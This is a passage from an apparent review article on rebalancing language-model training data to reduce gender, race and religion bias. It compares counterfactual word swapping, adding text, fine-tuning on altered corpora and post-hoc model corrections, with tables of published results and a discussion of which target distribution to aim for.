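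The copies also make the corpus larger, by about 59 per cent when Trhlik and colleagues did this. A developer can avoid the growth by replacing sentences instead of copying them, but the direction of the swap then matters. In *Textual Data Bias Detection and Mitigation*, Görge, Gannamaneni and colleagues (2025) worked with a corpus in which male words made up about 72 per cent of the gendered words. The basic version of their method therefore swapped only male words for female ones, with a probability of one half. This makes women more visible overall, but it strengthens the link between women and nursing. In the nurse example, swapping half of the "he" sentences would leave 325 with "she" and 25 with "he", a ratio of thirteen to one.

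Swapping demographic terms can also produce nonsense or falsehoods. "Muslims fast during Ramadan" becomes false if the swap replaces "Muslims" with "Hindus". *Language Models Get a Gender Makeover* (2023), which replaces gendered words with neutral phrases, gives "She needs a gynecologist" as a sentence where gender matters.

Görge and colleagues measured how often this goes wrong. They compared the basic method with a more careful one, which skips sentences that seem political or historical, usually uses a language model to choose the replacement word, and uses a language model to check the result. One person judged 100 sentences for each version. Sentences that the method rightly left unchanged counted as correct.

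| Trait | Method | Sentences swapped | Reduction in imbalance | Judged correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | Basic | 190,000 | 44% | 40% |
| Gender | Careful | 80,000 | 63% | 77% |
| Age | Basic | 18,000 | 85% | 23% |
| Age | Careful | 1,300 | 6% | 78% |
| Religion | Basic | 6,100 | 47% | 6% |
| Religion | Careful | 1,200 | 7% | 46% |

"Imbalance" means how far the groups' shares of mentions are from equal. For gender, the careful method did better on both counts. For age and religion, it avoided mistakes mainly by changing very little. Görge and colleagues explain that English sentences often contain a gendered pronoun even when gender is irrelevant to the topic, while writers seldom mention age or religion unless it is relevant. Swapping is therefore easiest for gender, the trait that most of the research covers, and its success there is weak evidence that it would work for religion.

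### Adding text and changing sources

A developer could collect real sentences about male nurses instead of inventing them. Görge and colleagues describe oversampling text about an under-represented group or text written by its members, but they don't test either approach.

Adding text about a group can dilute stereotyped associations without removing any existing text. For example, doubling the number of sentences about Arabs, with none of the new ones mentioning terrorism, halves the probability that a sentence about Arabs contains "terrorist". For a group with few pages on the web, though, the developer may run out of new text and have to repeat the old. A language model could write more, but it may introduce its own stereotypes. Trhlik and colleagues suspected this when they had Llama 3.3 rewrite the toxic sentences in their corpus and bias fell surprisingly little.

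Adding text written by members of a group changes the counts less predictably, because people don't write mainly about their own identity. Filters remove some of this text from the crawl, so loosening a filter that removes too much of one dialect may be the easiest way to add it.

Changing the mix of sources is easy, but its effect on bias is hard to control. When *Tracing LLM Bias across Training* left out Reddit, the gender scores moved closer to neutral on both of its tests, but the race scores moved in opposite directions.

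### Models trained on altered text

Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023), in *Pythia*, ran an early experiment on pretraining. Starting from saved copies of four models with between 70 million and 6.9 billion parameters, they repeated the last 7 per cent of training. They kept the text and its order the same but replaced masculine pronouns with feminine ones. For the model with 1.4 billion parameters, they also repeated the last 21 per cent. They then tested the models on WinoBias, whose sentences each contain two jobs and a pronoun, and on the gender pairs in CrowS-Pairs.

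Stereotyped answers became less common at every model size, with only a marginal loss in general language ability. On WinoBias, the largest model overcorrected, favoring the pronoun that contradicts the stereotype.

Overall counts can't explain so large a change. Suppose the full training text pairs "engineer" with "he" 300 times and with "she" 50 times, spread evenly. Changing "he" to "she" in the last 7 per cent of the text alters 21 sentences, leaving 279 with "he" and 71 with "she", still almost four to one. Text near the end of training apparently has more influence than its share of the corpus would suggest. If so, developers may not need to rebalance a whole corpus, but ordinary text later in training could also undo the effect.

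However, the intervention removed "he" almost entirely for a time instead of balancing the pronouns, which made the text about nurses more one-sided. A model that had merely learned to prefer "she" would get about half the answers "right" on a test with equal numbers of male and female jobs, and would look unbiased. This can't explain why the largest model went past neutral, but it could explain part of the fall in the others.

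Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues (2025), in *Rewriting History*, used a more precise swap. They found the WinoBias sentences that a model got right with the stereotyped pronoun but wrong with the other one. In documents that mentioned the jobs from those sentences, they changed the stereotyped pronouns to the opposite gender. One run made pronouns feminine for male-dominated jobs, and another made them masculine for female-dominated jobs. At an early point in pretraining, they trained OLMo 2 models with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters on the altered text for 500 and 150 steps respectively.

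The gap between stereotyped and other sentences narrowed in both models and for both sets of jobs, so a general drift towards "she" can't be the reason. But the researchers tested the models right after training them on the altered text. Nearly all of pretraining was still to come, and the effect might well have faded by the end of it.

A parallel experiment in the same paper, on facts such as capital cities, suggests why a gap could remain even after thorough editing. In the latest batch of text, Nadkarni and colleagues replaced every document that mentioned both halves of a fact. The models learned fewer of the facts, but their accuracy stayed 31 to 67 percentage points above that of always guessing the most common answer. They presumably learned the rest from earlier text and indirect links, and they could learn stereotypes the same way.

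Trhlik and colleagues trained models on swapped text from start to finish, which was practical because each run of their small model took about 30 GPU-hours. Adding a gender-swapped copy of every gendered sentence clearly limited the growth of bias, and the result held across several random seeds. To test whether the extra text alone was responsible, they also trained a model on a corpus with the same number of ordinary sentences duplicated. It learned language as slowly as the first model, but its bias fell only slightly. Using a language model to randomly change references to both race and gender worked even better, and slightly improved the trained model's language ability.

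These are the cleanest results in favour of rebalancing, but the models are tiny and fill in missing words instead of writing text. Trhlik and colleagues recommend using these models to find promising methods that others should then check on larger models.

### Rebalancing at the fine-tuning stage

Most researchers can't afford to pretrain a large model, so they fine-tune an existing one on altered text. *Exploring and Mitigating Gender Bias in Encoder-Based Transformer Models* (2025), for instance, continues the training of BERT-style models on news sentences about 60 occupations, each paired with a gender-swapped copy. Görge and colleagues showed that such experiments need a control model fine-tuned on the same kind of text without the changes, a step that many studies leave out.

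They fine-tuned three models with between 600 million and 8 billion parameters. The table gives their results for the largest, Llama 3.1 8B. A CrowS-Pairs score of 50 per cent is neutral. The model also completed sentences such as "The nurse is a ...", and the last two columns give the female share of the gendered words it wrote (calculated from the published scores).

| Version of the model | CrowS-Pairs | Female share, ten "female" jobs | Female share, ten "male" jobs |
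|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 64.1% | 71% | 21% |
| Fine-tuned on unaltered text | 60.3% | 60% | 20% |
| Fine-tuned on text with basic swaps | 63.1% | 85% | 64% |
| Fine-tuned on text with careful swaps | 62.5% | 74% | 53% |

Training on either altered corpus seemed to improve the original model's CrowS-Pairs score, but training on the unaltered text improved it more. Without this control, a reader would have attributed the improvement to the swaps. Two other bias tests showed the same pattern for this model.

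In the completion test, the model described people in stereotypically male jobs as women about half the time after the careful swaps, up from a fifth. But it also described people in stereotypically female jobs as women more often than the control did, as expected when the swaps only turn "he" into "she". The altered corpus also had its strongest stereotypes removed, so the swaps may not account for the whole difference.

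The altered corpus had only 18.7 million tokens, while models of this kind train on trillions. Görge and colleagues think this may be too little to override what a model learned in pretraining, and they recommend rebalancing at every stage where a developer has the resources to do it.

### Correcting the model instead

A developer can also change the trained model instead of the text. Chand, Baca and Ferrara (2025), in *No Free Lunch in Language Model Bias Mitigation?*, tested four ways of doing this on ten models. Two of the methods find a direction in the model's internal activity that separates, say, "he is" from "she is", and subtract it as the model runs, one at a single layer and the other at the last five. The third method edits some of the model's parameters, and the fourth adds a prompt that asks for unbiased answers. Each experiment targeted one type of bias (gender, race, religion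 or profession) and then measured all four.

Their main score combines bias with coherence. If *C* is the percentage of cases in which the model prefers a sensible continuation to an unrelated one, and *S* is the percentage in which it prefers the stereotype to its opposite, the score is

*C* × min(*S*, 100 − *S*) / 50.

A model with *C* = 90 and *S* = 60 scores 72. If a correction lowers *S* to 55 but also lowers *C* to 78, the score falls to about 70, although the model is less biased.

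The score for the targeted trait improved significantly in 20.6 per cent of the 160 experiments. Scores for the other traits got significantly worse in 31.5 per cent of the comparisons. Parameter editing reduced the preference for stereotypes most often, in 72.5 per cent of runs, but it was trained on examples from the same benchmark. Subtracting a direction at one layer did so in 35 per cent. The results for religion are less certain because that test has 78 examples.

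Poor results for later correction don't prove that rebalancing works better. Chand and colleagues tested no pretraining method, and the studies of rebalanced text mostly tested gender, so they would have missed similar damage to other traits. There is some reason to expect such damage. George and colleagues point out that even after a corpus gives men and women equal shares of every job, "engineer" can still be closer to "handsome" than to "sentimental", because sentences that mention no gender also link those words. Swapping genders also doesn't change how often the engineers in the text are white.

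Correcting bias later takes far fewer resources than rebalancing the training data, and a developer can adjust the correction for each use of a model. Rebalancing fixes one choice for every user before training begins. Trhlik and colleagues come closest to a direct comparison because they tried both approaches on the same small architecture. Both could lower bias, but some later corrections also reduced the model's accuracy, and one aimed at race reduced accuracy without lowering the model's overall bias. A comparison on a large model, with the same target and tests for several traits, would be more useful than another study of either approach alone.

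### Which distribution to aim for

A developer rebalancing a corpus can choose among three main targets: equal association for every group, real-world proportions, and the text's existing distribution.

The case for equal associations is strongest when a system deals with individuals, because an association that is accurate on average can still be wrong about a particular nurse. Models can also exaggerate the skew in their training text, as Thaler and colleagues found with OLMo, so a model trained on text that matches the workforce may still be more skewed than the workforce.

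Matching the associations in the text to real-world statistics keeps the model accurate, which matters to someone who asks what share of nurses are women or a planner who needs to estimate how many uniforms to order. The argument for leaving the text unchanged is that any edit replaces a record of what people wrote with a developer's opinion of what they should have written. Developers who leave it unchanged can still correct the model for uses where the skew does harm.

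None of these targets is as simple as it sounds. Matching "real-world proportions", for instance, requires choosing a measure first. In the nurse example, women are six in seven of the nurses in the text. If they also hold six in seven nursing jobs, the text matches the workforce exactly. But because the text mentions men more often than women, a woman in it is nine times as likely as a man to appear with the word "nurse", while in a population with equal numbers of men and women, a woman would be only six times as likely as a man to be a nurse. By this second measure, the same text exaggerates the association.

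Equalizing mentions across groups is problematic when some groups are small. In the corpus that Görge and colleagues used, words for Christians appeared 16,725 times and words for Buddhists 377 times. Equal shares for the five religions they counted would require nearly fifteen times as many mentions of Buddhists. Görge and colleagues doubt that equal shares make sense for minorities, since an unequal distribution may not be a bias. They note that their measure can use population shares instead. Hindus far outnumber Jews worldwide, so matching world population shares would require more mentions of Hindus than of Jews, whereas the corpus mentions Jews almost six times as often as Hindus.

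For occupations, equal representation of genders seems the better target wherever gender is incidental to the sentence. Employment statistics teach a model more about the workforce than a sentence like "The nurse said she would call back", and swapping the pronoun there makes nothing false. Sentences that report the statistics should stay as they are. The case for no change is weakest where the text is inaccurate, as it is about women's ages in the online media that Guilbeault and colleagues studied.

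Crime reporting is harder to rebalance. Very few members of any group are terrorists, so if the word "terrorist" appeared only in proportion to their numbers, the corpus would contain almost no reports of terrorism. News covers unusual events and isn't meant to match the proportions of the population. A developer could instead aim for the right ratio between groups, but would need crime figures to set it. Arrests and convictions depend partly on whom the police pursue, so these figures can carry over the bias that the developer wants to remove.

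An equal limit on negative regard avoids those figures, but 1 per cent seems far too strict. It thins out reporting on white supremacists along with insults to white people, and a model ought to know about white supremacists. A limit of 10 per cent for every group would be just as equal, and a group with 200 negative sentences in 1,000 would lose 111 of them instead of 192. A developer could also thin out only the reports that mention a suspect's race for no apparent reason, though these would probably be hard to identify automatically.

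The case for making no change is strongest for historical text. "The judge gave his ruling in 1850" describes a period when judges were men, and changing "his" to "her" would teach a model something false about the past and hide the exclusion of women. Görge and colleagues use keywords and dates to find and skip such sentences, though this method will miss some. Leaving old books unchanged does little harm in any case, because they are a tiny part of a corpus such as Dolma. A model may still apply the pattern to judges today, but adding modern text about women judges would address this without changing the old text.
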